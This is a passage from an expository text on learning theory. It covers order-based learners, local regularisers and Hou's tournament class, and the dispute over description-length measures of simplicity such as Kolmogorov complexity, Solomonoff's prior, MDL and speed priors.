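So far the preference has stayed fixed while the version space shrank. Research on machine teaching, where a teacher chooses examples to lead a learner to a target hypothesis, also considers learners whose preferences depend on their current hypothesis. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes such a learner by a function σ(h′; h), which measures how reluctant it is to move from its current hypothesis h to h′. After each example, the learner moves to the member of the new version space with the lowest σ. If σ depends only on h′, the preference is global and amounts to a ranking, possibly with ties. If σ also depends on h, the preference is local.

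One of their examples is a learner that looks for a target on a grid and is told, one point at a time, where the target is not. It moves to the nearest remaining point and prefers larger coordinates when distances are equal. Suppose the grid is a row of points numbered 1 to 5 and the learner starts at 3. If it is told "not 3" and then "not 4", it moves to 4 and then to 5. If it is told "not 4" first, it stays at 3, and then "not 3" sends it to 2. Both sequences leave the version space {1, 2, 5}, but the learner ends at different points, so it is not order-based, even though it never abandons a hypothesis that still fits. If it were given both examples at once, it would rank the points by their distance from 3.

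Chen and colleagues compared a teacher who watches the learner's current hypothesis with one who plans the whole lesson in advance. Watching doesn't reduce the number of examples needed when the learner has a global preference, but it can when preferences are local and allow ties. On a grid with sides of length n, the reduction grows at least in proportion to n.

*Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching*, a 2019 follow-up, covers more learners by letting the preference depend on the version space too. But "preference" then no longer rules anything out. Any deterministic rule for choosing from the version space, including the cyclic learner's, fits the scheme if we give its pick a σ of 0 and everything else a σ of 1. Economists face a similar problem. As Dziewulski and colleagues note, a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles could have made any purchases.

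Preferences change in a more disciplined way when each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to each hypothesis's score. In *Inductive Inference*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (2003) consider a predictor who can rank a set of possibilities given any finite memory of past cases. They prove that, under certain consistency conditions, each possibility x and case c can be assigned a number v(x, c) so that the predictor ranks possibilities by the sum of these numbers over the cases in memory. Kernel methods, which classify a new input by adding up the support from similar past inputs, are a special case. When the possibilities are theories, they show that the numbers can be read as log-likelihoods, the logarithms of the probabilities each theory gives to the cases.

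The central condition, combination, requires that if x is at least as plausible as y given each of two separate memories, it is also at least as plausible given both together. A later paper, *Simplicity and likelihood* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 2010), explains why a preference for simplicity can violate this condition. Suppose a complex theory starts 3 points behind a simple one, and each of two databases favours the complex theory by 2 points. The simple theory wins by 1 point on either database alone but loses by 1 on the two combined. This reversal does not happen with order-based learners. If two samples each lead such a learner to h, then h fits both and nothing that outranks it fits either, so the pooled sample leads to h as well.

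To allow for simplicity, the 2010 paper weakens the combination condition and adds a constant for each theory, giving the score

w(h) + Σ v(h, x),

where the sum runs over the observations x. The constant w(h) can stand for a complexity penalty or the logarithm of a prior probability. Order-based learners fit this formula. Let w follow the ranking, and let v be 0 for a correct prediction and −M for an error. If M is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest w, every hypothesis without errors beats every hypothesis with one, and the highest-ranked fitting hypothesis wins. With a smaller M, the learner may accept some errors for the sake of a hypothesis it prefers.

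An additive score cannot capture evidence whose meaning depends on how symptoms combine, as Gilboa and Schmeidler illustrate with a medical example. A common disease often produces one of two symptoms but rarely both, while a rare disease tends to produce both. Seeing either symptom twice in the same patient points to the common disease, and seeing each of them once points to the rare one. Adding fixed scores for the separate symptoms cannot reproduce these judgements. Two observations of each symptom can be grouped into two same-symptom pairs or two mixed pairs, and the total score is the same either way. The sums therefore cannot favour the common disease for both same-symptom pairs and the rare disease for both mixed pairs. To recognise such combinations, a learner needs either a richer description of each case, such as the patient's full set of symptoms, or a non-additive score.

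## Which learning problems an ordering is enough to solve

Even if a network fails the no-cycle test, an order-based learner might solve the same problems. Theorists have asked, for several models of learning, whether a successful order-based learner exists for every problem that some learner can solve. The answer depends on what counts as success and on whether the ordering ranks hypotheses, ranks sets of evidence, or ranks hypotheses separately at each test input.

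### Learning in the limit

In the setting called learning in the limit, the learner receives an endless stream of data and may revise its hypothesis any number of times. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the true hypothesis, even if it cannot detect that it has done so.

The enumeration learner puts the hypotheses in a list h₁, h₂, h₃, … and always returns the first one that fits the data so far. Suppose h₅ is the truth and the data eventually include every input with its correct label. Each of the four earlier hypotheses mislabels some input, so the data eventually rule out all four, and from then on the learner returns h₅. The order of the list affects how long the learner takes to settle on the truth, but not whether it does.

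The order matters more when the data can never contradict some wrong hypotheses. *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2016) studies learners that observe properties of the true state of the world one at a time, but never observe that a property is absent. Suppose a light is red or blue and may also blink. Someone watching a steady red light never gets proof that it won't blink later. If the watcher ranks "blinking red" above "steady red", no observation of a steady light will correct the mistake. A ranking that works must put "steady" above "blinking" for each colour, because a blink would refute "steady".

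In Baltag and colleagues' framework, a problem is a question about the state. It is solvable if some learner, of any kind, eventually settles on the right answer whatever the true state is. One kind of learner starts with a plausibility order on the states, drops those that the observations rule out, and believes whatever holds in the most plausible states that remain. Baltag and colleagues call this conditioning and prove that it solves every solvable problem. They split the question into finer answers and work out which of them must rank above which. These requirements contain no cycle, so they extend to a complete order.

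An ordering may need to distinguish possibilities that the question groups together. Suppose we ask only whether a light belongs to the group {steady red, blinking blue} or the group {blinking red, steady blue}. If the watcher ranks just the two groups, with {steady red, blinking blue} first, they will forever mistake a steady blue light for a blinking blue one. With the other group first, they will mistake a steady red light for a blinking red one, and if the groups are tied, both cases remain undecided. Ranking the four states individually, with steady above blinking, solves the problem. The structure of this example comes from Konstantin Genin.

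The order may also have no highest-ranked state. Suppose the state is a whole number, and each observation gives an upper limit on it, such as "at most 7". If the number is 7, the learner eventually sees "at most 7" and never anything tighter, so it has to guess the largest number that the data allow. The ranking must therefore put 1 above 0, 2 above 1, and so on without end. After one observation, only finitely many numbers remain, and the learner can return the highest-ranked one. Before any observation, no number ranks highest, so the learner believes of every n that the true number is greater than n, and these beliefs cannot all be true. If we require every set of states to have a most plausible member, conditioning can no longer solve this problem. Baltag and colleagues regard occasional inconsistency of this kind as unavoidable in a method that solves every solvable problem.

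### Sequential prediction

A learner can predict well without identifying the true hypothesis. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (Lu, 2026) studies a model in which inputs arrive one at a time, in any order. For each input, the learner predicts a label of 0 or 1 and then sees the correct label. A single unknown hypothesis from a class H determines all the correct labels. The learner succeeds if it makes finitely many mistakes on every such sequence, where the number of mistakes may depend on the hypothesis and the sequence.

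Ranking hypotheses is enough when the domain is countable. Lu shows that learning on such a domain can succeed exactly when the hypothesis class H is also countable, in which case the enumeration learner succeeds. Each mistake rules out at least one hypothesis ranked above the true one, so if the true hypothesis is ranked fifth, the learner makes at most four mistakes.

Larger domains need a different argument. Suppose the inputs are well-ordered, meaning that every nonempty set of them has a first member, and each hypothesis gives 1 before some threshold and 0 from there on. A learner can start by predicting 1 everywhere, then use the latest threshold consistent with the data. Each mistake moves the threshold to an earlier input. A well-order has no infinite descending sequence, so the learner makes only finitely many mistakes. However, Lu shows that on an uncountable domain, the number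 of mistakes may have no bound that depends on the target alone.

The main theorem extends this idea of descent to every class. Call a finite set of labelled examples a trace if some member of H fits all of it, and put all the traces in one linear order. The selected evidence of a trace is whichever of its subsets comes earliest in the order. Some learner makes only finitely many mistakes on every sequence if and only if there is an order that meets two conditions:

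- **Conflict separation:** if two traces give opposite labels to the same input, they have different selected evidence.
- **Well-foundedness for each target:** among the traces that agree with any one member of H, no infinite sequence moves ever earlier in the order.

Given such an order, we can construct a successful learner and prove that its mistakes run out:

1. For each possible piece of selected evidence r, collect all the traces that have r as their selected evidence. By conflict separation they never disagree, so together they give each input at most one label. Let the predictor g_r use those labels, and answer 0 on any input that they leave out.
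2. After each example, find the selected evidence of the data so far and predict with the corresponding g_r.
3. More data means more subsets to choose from, so the selected evidence either stays the same or moves earlier.
4. Suppose g_r makes a mistake and the selected evidence is still r once the correct label arrives. The enlarged trace would then be one of those used to build g_r, which would have predicted that label correctly. So every mistake moves the selected evidence strictly earlier.
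5. Infinitely many mistakes would therefore produce an infinite descent among the traces of one target, which well-foundedness rules out.

For example, let H contain every function on the natural numbers that equals 1 on only finitely many inputs. We order the traces by putting those with more positive examples first, then those with fewer examples overall, and we break the remaining ties by any fixed well-order. The earliest subset of a trace is then exactly the set of its positive examples. If the data are 3→0, 5→1 and 8→0, the learner selects 5→1 as evidence and predicts 1 on 5 and 0 everywhere else. Each mistake reveals a new positive input, so the learner makes at most six mistakes on a target with six positive inputs.

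This order meets both conditions. If one trace gives 1 on an input and another gives 0, only the first has that input among its positive examples, so their selected evidence differs. A fixed target has finitely many positive inputs, so its traces cannot keep gaining positive examples. Across the whole class, however, the order descends without end, because there are traces with one positive example, two, three and so on.

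Lu proves the converse by starting from any successful learner and feeding it examples from a trace, choosing only ones it currently gets wrong, until it gets the whole trace right. These examples become the selected evidence. Because the learner makes only finitely many mistakes on any one target, the histories of its mistakes can be ordered without an infinite descent for that target. A formal version of the main theorem exists in the proof-checking language Lean.

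The theorem orders sets of evidence, not hypotheses, and a predictor g_r need not belong to H. In the example, the order amounts to a ranking of hypotheses because the learner always predicts with the function that has the fewest 1s among those that fit the evidence. The example doesn't show that such a ranking is enough for every class. The theorem also doesn't define simplicity, and Lu notes that reading the order as a form of Ockham's razor would require further assumptions.

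### Two labels and random samples

Unlike these two models, PAC learning (short for "probably approximately correct") limits how long a learner may take to succeed. The examples are independent draws from an unknown distribution, and a member of H labels them. For every ε and δ greater than 0, there must be a sample size, the same for every distribution and target, at and above which the learner's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

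When there are only two labels, whether this is possible depends on the VC dimension of H, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses in H can label in every possible way, or infinity if there is no limit. For example, if each hypothesis marks an upright rectangle in the mango square as "good", four mangoes arranged in a diamond can receive all 16 labellings. Five mangoes can never receive every labelling, because a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of them contains the rest too. The VC dimension of these rectangles is therefore 4.

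Blumer and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, proved that a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. In that case, any rule that always returns a fitting member of the class succeeds with a sample of size

max((4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε)).

For the rectangles, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2,250 examples. Any ranking is enough. Even a learner whose preferences form a cycle has the same guarantee, because the guarantee comes from restricting the learner to H.

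The choice of ranking can still matter under a stricter test. Dughmi (2025), in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, describes the transductive model, in which an adversary chooses n inputs and a target, one label is hidden at random, and the learner predicts it from the others. A learner that picks an arbitrary rectangle that fits the visible labels can be wrong every time, while one that always picks the smallest such rectangle errs with probability at most 4/n, because it can err only if the hidden label belongs to one of the four positive points that fix the rectangle's sides. The same classes are learnable in the transductive and PAC models if learners may return functions outside the class.

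### When there are many labels

When the number of possible labels is unlimited, some learnable classes cannot be learned by choosing the highest-ranked hypothesis that fits the data, whatever the ranking. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz construct such a class in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014). A small version has 100 inputs and one hypothesis for each set A of 50 inputs. The hypothesis labels each input in A with the name of the set and every other input with a star. A single example from A reveals the target, and a learner that has seen only stars can safely predict a star everywhere. But a ranking cannot select that constant prediction, because every hypothesis in the class labels half the inputs with the name of its set.

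A learner that can return only members of the class does much worse. Suppose the data are uniform over the 50 inputs outside A, and the learner has seen ten of them, all with stars. It must choose a set of 50 from the 90 remaining inputs. Averaged over the possible targets, its choice is wrong on 44 per cent of new data. The number of examples it needs grows with the number of inputs, and in the infinite version no sample size is enough. Order-based learners always return a member of the class, so they fail too.

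This leaves open whether a more flexible ordering would work. Asilis, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problem*, asked whether local regularisation can learn every learnable problem with many labels. A local regulariser gives each hypothesis h a score ψ(h, x) that also depends on the test input x. To predict at x, the learner uses the label given by the hypothesis in the version space with the lowest score at x. Each test input therefore has its own ranking of hypotheses, fixed before the data arrive. One motivation, Dughmi explains, is that a hypothesis may be simple in one part of the domain and complex in another.

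Local regularisers can combine predictions from different hypotheses into a function outside the class, which is enough to learn the class of Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz. One such regulariser scores each hypothesis 0 at inputs where it outputs a star and 1 where it outputs the name of its set. Until a set's name appears in the data, the learner predicts a star at every input where some hypothesis that fits the data outputs one. These inputs include all those where the target outputs a star.

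In *Local Regularizers Are Not Transductive Learners*, Jafar, Asilis and Dughmi (2025) found a learnable class that no local regulariser can learn in the transductive model. Each hypothesis divides a large domain into halves and gives each half its own label. The two labels together identify the hypothesis, but either one alone reveals almost nothing about it or the other label, as in cryptographic secret sharing. For its error to shrink towards zero, a learner would need preferences among hypotheses that form a cycle at a typical test input, and no score can produce a cycle. They conjectured that local regularisers also cannot learn this class in the PAC model, but could not prove it. Their transductive proof relies on a mistake at a single hidden input, which may have almost no probability under a PAC distribution.

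### Hou's tournaments

In *Local Regularization Does Not Characterize Multiclass PAC Learnability*, Hou (2026) settled the PAC question with a different class, in which the mistakes are spread over many inputs. Each input is the full set of results of a tournament in which every pair of q players meets once, with no draws. Each pair of players has one hypothesis, which returns the winner of their match. The class includes these hypotheses for every q ≥ 3.

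This class is easy to learn. If two players' names have appeared as labels, they identify the pair. If only one name has appeared, the learner predicts that name every time. The learner's error is large only if the other player often wins but never appears in the sample. Therefore ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough, however many players there are, or 37 examples for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

To see why local regularisers fail, fix a test tournament. The scores put all its matches in a single order, with ties broken by a fixed rule. The argument has five steps:

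1. Choose one of Ann's matches as the target, and draw training tournaments uniformly from those in which she wins it. Every label is then "Ann". After n examples, the version space contains the target and any of her other matches that she won in all n tournaments. Each of these others survives with probability 2⁻ⁿ, independently of the rest.
2. In a new tournament where Ann wins the target match, the right prediction is "Ann". The learner finds the highest-ranked surviving match and names its winner, so it errs exactly when Ann lost that match. Guarding against such errors means ranking her wins above her losses.
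3. Any other player could have been the label instead, so the same must hold for all of them. Suppose Ann beat Bea, Bea beat Cleo and Cleo beat Ann. Putting Ann's win above her loss places Ann–Bea above Cleo–Ann. For Bea, Bea–Cleo must be above Ann–Bea, and for Cleo, Cleo–Ann must be above Bea–Cleo. These requirements form a cycle, so at least one of the three players has a loss ranked above a win.
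4. In a random tournament, each group of three players forms such a cycle with probability 1/4. Every cycle contributes a different misranked pair of matches, because two matches that share a player determine all three players. The average number of misranked pairs is therefore at least a quarter of the number of groups of three.
5. A misranked pair causes an error when the lost match survives and everything ranked above it drops out. Hou sets n to log₂(q − 1), rounded up, so that on average no more than about one competing match survives. Adding up the errors and averaging over all targets gives an expected error of at least 1/(48e), or about 0.8 per cent, whatever the scores.

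With five players and two training examples, each competing match survives with probability 1/4. Suppose the scores rank Ann's four matches in the order loss, win, loss, win, and the last is the target. The learner errs if the first match survives (probability 0.25) or if the first two drop out and the third survives (probability 0.14), so it is wrong 39 per cent of the time.

With enough data, a PAC learner must be able to push its error below any positive level, including 0.8 per cent. Here, however many examples the learner sees, a larger tournament brings the error back to that level. With 1,025 players the bound applies after 10 examples, and with about a million players it applies after 20. The simple learner makes no mistakes on these targets after its first example, because it keeps answering "Ann".

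The result depends on the number of players, and therefore of labels, being unlimited. For any fixed number of players the class is finite, and a learner that picks any hypothesis fitting the data will eventually learn it. Allowing ties does not change the result, because a local regulariser by definition learns a class only if every way of breaking its ties works, and Hou shows that for every local regulariser at least one way fails.

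### Scores that depend on unlabelled data

The impossibility results apply to scores that are fixed before the learner sees any inputs. If the scores may depend on the inputs in the sample, but not on their labels, every learnable problem with many labels has a local regulariser that learns it. Dughmi and his collaborators derived this from a matching problem. For a given set of inputs, one side contains the labellings with one label missing and the other contains the complete labellings that H allows. A learner matches each incomplete labelling to a complete one, and its error is low if it matches every complete labelling to nearly all of its incomplete versions. The scores come from an optimisation problem over these matchings.

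The tournament class shows how unlabelled inputs can help. Suppose a pair of players scores 0 if the same player won their match in every training tournament and in the test tournament, and 1 otherwise. Suppose also that all the training labels are "Ann", and that she wins the target match in the test tournament too. The target match then scores 0. Any other match that fits the labels scores 0 only if Ann also won it in the test tournament, so every lowest-scoring match that fits the labels gives the right answer. The learner can fail only when the test tournament is the first in which Ann loses the target match, and this becomes unlikely as the sample grows. The learner still ranks hypotheses, but it chooses the ranking after seeing the inputs.

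In *Proper Learnability and the Role of Unlabeled Data* (2025), Asilis, Devic and colleagues prove that if the learner knows the distribution of the inputs, any finite learning problem has an optimal learner that returns only hypotheses from its class. That learner uses a randomised form of regularisation, so its choices need not follow a single ranking.

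## Simplicity as description length

The most ambitious proposal for choosing among the hypotheses in a version space is to rank them by the length of their shortest description. Anything a computer can represent has such a length, so one measure would cover every learning problem. But a description has to be in some language, and most of the dispute over this proposal is about whether the choice of language matters.

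### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program measure that Goldblum and colleagues used, depends on a programming language U. If U(p) is what the program p prints before it stops, and we count length in bits, the complexity of a string x is

K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

For a hypothesis, the relevant program is the shortest one that computes the output from the input. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line loop can print it. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and its shortest program almost certainly contains the whole string. The third is irregular but has four 0s for every 1, and that imbalance alone lets a suitable code shorten it to about 7,200 bits. No program can compute K, the length of the shortest program, for every string,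 because some shorter candidates never halt and there is no general way to tell which.

The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s, limits how much the language matters. For any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U. Putting the interpreter in front of any V-program makes it a U-program, so K_U(x) exceeds K_V(x) by at most the interpreter's length. The same argument works in the other direction. It requires that U can read the V-program unchanged. The theorem fails for a universal machine described in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), which accepts programs only as runs of 1s, so that a 20-bit program can turn into a run of about a million.

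The constant doesn't depend on x, but it does depend on the pair of languages. For any fixed pair, the difference in complexity per bit goes to zero as strings get longer, but for a fixed string, we can choose languages that make the two complexities differ by any amount. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts that Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands.

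Even a modest constant can change a ranking. Suppose c is 200 bits. If g's description is more than 400 bits longer than h's in one language, it is also longer in the other, because each length can shift by at most 200 bits. Pairs closer than that can swap places. A table of outputs for any of the 256 functions in the three-bit example takes only 8 bits, so the theorem does not constrain their order. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which studies short sequences, addresses this problem by using a small language in which complexity is computable.

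### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff turned program length into a probability. Feed a universal machine with tosses of a fair coin. The prior probability of x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out any that would still produce x with their last bits removed. To predict the next bit after x, divide M(x1) by M(x). A closely related version gives each hypothesis h the weight 2^(−K(h)). Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present this as a union of two old maxims: Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits, and Occam's to prefer the simplest.

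The weighted version limits total prediction loss, where a predictor's loss is the sum of −log₂ of the probability it gave to each bit that occurred. A mixture that gives predictor i the weight w assigns every sequence at least w times the probability that i does, so its total loss exceeds i's by at most −log₂ w. With weights 2^(−K), the mixture's loss exceeds that of a rule with a 100-bit program by at most 100 bits, however long the sequence. Changing the language changes this bound by at most a constant.

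This predictor averages over all the programs that fit, so it is not order-based. An order-based learner would use only the shortest one, with a fixed rule for ties. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* finds that predictions from the single shortest program converge when a deterministic program generates the data. It proves fast convergence only for the probabilities of symbols that occur; for other symbols, convergence can be slow.

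### A two-part code

The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978, replaces the general-purpose language with a restricted one in which lengths are computable. In its simplest form, the learner returns the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) the number needed to describe the data with its help. A hypothesis that fits well leaves only a few errors to list.

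Take 40 examples, five for each of the eight inputs in the three-bit problem. The labels agree with "x1" except that three of the five examples with input 011 have the label 1. The sender and receiver both know the inputs, so only the labels need describing, and sending them as they stand takes 40 bits. The code for hypotheses works as follows:

- **A conjunction** starts with a 0. Each of the three inputs then takes 1 bit if it is absent, and 2 bits if it appears plain or negated. "x1" costs 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 5 bits.
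- **Any other function** starts with a 1, followed by its eight outputs, which makes 9 bits.

To describe the labels, the sender first gives the number of errors, e, using log₂ 41 bits, and then identifies which of the 40 examples are errors, using log₂ C(40, e) bits.

| Hypothesis | Errors | L(H) | L(D given H) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 1 | 17 | 4 | 41.7 | 45.7 |
| x1 | 3 | 5 | 18.6 | 23.6 |
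| x1 or (x2 and x3) | 2 | 9 | 15.0 | 24.0 |

MDL returns "x1", although another hypothesis makes fewer errors. If a fourth 011 example had the label 1, the totals would be 26.8 for "x1" and 19.7 for "x1 or (x2 and x3)". The learner would then switch, because the exception would be regular enough that including it in the hypothesis would shorten the total description.

The result also depends on the code. Suppose the single bit 1 now stands for "x1 or (x2 and x3)", while conjunctions begin with 00 and tables with 01. The original sample then takes 24.6 bits to describe using "x1" and 16.0 using "x1 or (x2 and x3)", so the learner returns the second hypothesis. Both codes are legitimate. Grünwald points out that for many kinds of model, any fixed code eventually leads to the true hypothesis, but this doesn't help in choosing a code for a small sample. He also warns against letting the code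 change with the sample size. A designer could then give the shortest descriptions at each size to hypotheses that memorise samples of that size, and the learner would keep overfitting however large the sample grew.

Later versions of MDL give each model, such as the class of all quadratics, a single code for the data instead of describing individual hypotheses. The code length includes a term that grows with the model's ability to fit random data. This term does not depend on how anyone writes down the hypotheses, but the analyst still has to choose the models. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, describe a general form in which "luckiness functions" replace priors and penalties, so the analyst still supplies a preference.

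### Any hypothesis can be the simple one

One argument for simplicity seems not to depend on the choice of description language. The weights in a prior add up to at most 1, so at most 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. If there are infinitely many hypotheses, then for any positive threshold, all but finitely many have weights below it. A uniform prior over them is impossible, since equal positive weights would have an infinite sum and weights of zero would add up to zero.

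If a measure of complexity places finitely many hypotheses at each level, a prior's weights must eventually shrink towards zero as complexity rises. In that weak sense, every prior over an infinite class favours simplicity. But this is true for every such measure, including perverse ones, and it allows any order among the first million hypotheses. A prior could put nearly all its weight on hypotheses about 1,000 bits long and almost none on shorter ones.

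It is easy to build a language that favours a chosen hypothesis h. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to do this by copying an existing universal machine but making one very short program stand for a long program of our choice. For example, "0" could mean "compute h", and "1" followed by any program q could mean "run q as before". Then h has a complexity of 1 bit, and the complexity of every other hypothesis increases by at most 1 bit. In the corresponding prior, h has at least half the probability. The new language is still universal, and the invariance theorem still holds, with a small constant in one direction and a large one in the other.

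There are few short programs, so no language can give every hypothesis a short one, but any given hypothesis has a short program in some language. Program length therefore favours no particular outcome until someone chooses the language.

Rathmanner and Hutter call such machines a philosophical nuisance, because hard-coding a long string requires knowing it in advance. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of "grue" is harder to dismiss. An emerald is grue if it is green and among the first million that anyone examines, or blue and not among them. If the first million emeralds examined were all green, they were also all grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" then fit every observation, but they predict different colours for the next emerald. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that learning by induction therefore requires us to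 distinguish predicates that we may project onto new cases from those that we may not.

Whether "green" or "grue" has the shorter description depends on which words the language treats as basic. If "green" and "blue" are basic, the definition of "grue" has to mention a number, one million. A simple code from Grünwald's tutorial uses 2 log₂ k + 1 bits for a whole number k, so writing "one million" takes about 41 bits. A prior based on description length then favours "green" over "grue" by about two trillion to one. But if the basic words are "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue for the first million and green afterwards, then "green" means "grue for the first million and bleen afterwards". "Green" now needs the extra 41 bits, and the prior favours "grue" by the same odds. Observing the first million emeralds doesn't change the odds in either language, because both hypotheses predict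 all of them correctly.

Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it successfully in many past predictions. Scorzato, in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, proposes instead that we must characterise the complexity of a theory's assumptions together with what counts as a direct measurement. Either answer may be right, but both rely on information beyond program length.

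### Do reasonable languages agree?

Rathmanner and Hutter defend the measure by restricting it to natural machines, which they define as those with a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. If a new language hides a long string behind the command "print j", its interpreter must contain the string, so the language fails the test. Any two languages that pass assign complexities that differ by at most a small constant. They suggest that processor assembly language is a fairly unbiased reference, though they concede that there is no agreed reference machine and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that the test only moves the choice to the reference machine. It also mentions Müller's unsuccessful 2010 attempt to derive a natural machine from how readily universal machines simulate one another.

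The test works well against languages with long strings built in, but badly against grue. An interpreter between the two colour vocabularies needs only the number one million and a rule for swapping two words, which takes far fewer than the hundreds of bits Kolmogorov was prepared to tolerate. A threshold strict enough to exclude the grue language would probably also exclude many ordinary programming languages.

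Their other defence is that the choice stops mattering as data accumulate, especially if the learner treats all earlier scientific knowledge as part of its sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, shows that this holds when a computable process generates the data, because every version of Solomonoff's predictor then converges to the right probabilities. But for any two versions, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. Even the qualified result does not set a time by which the versions must agree. In the grue example, the two learners would agree soon after the first disputed emerald, which is too late to help predict its colour.

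Sterkenburg's main criticism is that nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor. By Putnam's argument, any computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, so a predictor that succeeds on all of them cannot be computable. Running more and more programs approximates M(x) from below. But a prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, and the approximations to the ratio may rise and fall without any sign of how close they are to the true value. The user has to stop at some point to make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor without the universal guarantee.

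An actual predictor must use a computable description length, and there are many of these. Any prior P defines one, since some code describes each hypothesis h in about −log₂ P(h) bits. Every predictor therefore has a simplicity bias by some measure, and advice to prefer simple hypotheses rules nothing out unless it specifies the measure. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's under some choice of universal machine and finite limit on computation.

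Context tree weighting, which Rathmanner and Hutter recommend as an efficient approximation, averages over rules that predict the next symbol from a limited number of recent ones, giving more weight to rules with shorter codes. A short program can generate the digits of π, but the digits have no known pattern that such rules could exploit. The method favors short descriptions in its own language, which suits data where recent symbols help predict the next one.

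Rathmanner and Hutter treat the incomputable predictor as a gold standard, like perfect play in chess, which real programs approximate without searching the whole game. But all chess programs approximate the same game tree, whereas there are infinitely many Solomonoff predictors, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one over another. These predictors agree in the limit, but Neth, whom Sterkenburg cites, argued in 2023 that two computable approximations may fail to converge even on data from a computable source. So defending the incomputable predictor as an ideal to approximate undermines the argument that the choice of language stops mattering in the limit.

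It is also unclear whether simplicity produces the guarantee. The loss bound above holds for any positive weights, with −log₂ w in place of K. Sterkenburg notes that the same class of priors results if the machine's input comes from a different random source, such as a biased coin. If the coin gives 1 nine times in ten, a program of ten 1s has a probability of 0.35 and a program of three 0s has a probability of only 0.001, so the longer program gets more weight.

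These arguments refute the claim that universality makes one simplicity ranking objective, but they don't establish that the description lengths people use in practice disagree much on ordinary problems. That is an empirical question. In some experiments described below, researchers found that randomly initialised networks favour compressible functions, but they measured this preference relative to a particular compressor.

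### Time, circuits and parameters

Program length ignores how long the program runs. Levin's measure Kt adds the logarithm of the running time:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ time(p) }.

Schmidhuber's *The Speed Prior* (2002) proposed a prior that gives less probability to data that take longer to compute. He argued in *The New AI* that if a machine generates our data, it probably has limited computing resources, so the total probability of everything that takes longer than t steps to compute should be at most proportional to 1/t.

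*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) compares Schmidhuber's prior with a variant based directly on Kt. Up to a constant factor, a program of length ℓ that runs for t steps contributes 2^(−2ℓ)/t to Schmidhuber's prior and 2^(−ℓ)/t to the variant. It contributes 2^(−ℓ) to Solomonoff's prior. Suppose hypotheses g and h both fit the data, and each has only one program worth counting. The program for g is 100 bits long and runs for 2⁴⁰ steps, and the program for h is 120 bits long and runs for 2¹⁰ steps.

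| Prior | Weight of g | Weight of h | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹²⁰ | g |
| Kt variant | 2⁻¹⁴⁰ | 2⁻¹³⁰ | h |
| Schmidhuber | 2⁻²⁴⁰ | 2⁻²⁵⁰ | g |

Length and Kt rank these two programs in opposite orders. Despite its name, Schmidhuber's Speed Prior ranks them the same way length does, because it counts every bit of the program twice.

Both speed priors are computable, unlike Solomonoff's, but they are far from practical. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's takes exponential time and the Kt variant doubly exponential time, and that neither is computable in polynomial time. Both are also slightly less accurate than Solomonoff's prior. On a deterministic sequence computable in polynomial time, the number of errors the Kt variant makes grows at most logarithmically with the sequence's length.

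Circuit size counts the logic gates in the smallest circuit that computes a function on inputs of a fixed size. It can differ enormously from program length. Suppose the inputs are black-and-white images of a million pixels. One hypothesis outputs 1 when every pixel in a randomly chosen half of the image is black. Its circuit needs about 500,000 gates, but a program has to list the chosen pixels, which takes about a million bits. Another hypothesis is the function whose output table comes first alphabetically among the functions that need the most gates. A page of code can find it by exhaustive search, but its circuit needs at least about 2^1,000,000 / 1,000,000 gates. On any sample where the two hypotheses agree, a learner that ranks by program length prefers the second, and one that ranks by circuit size prefers the first.

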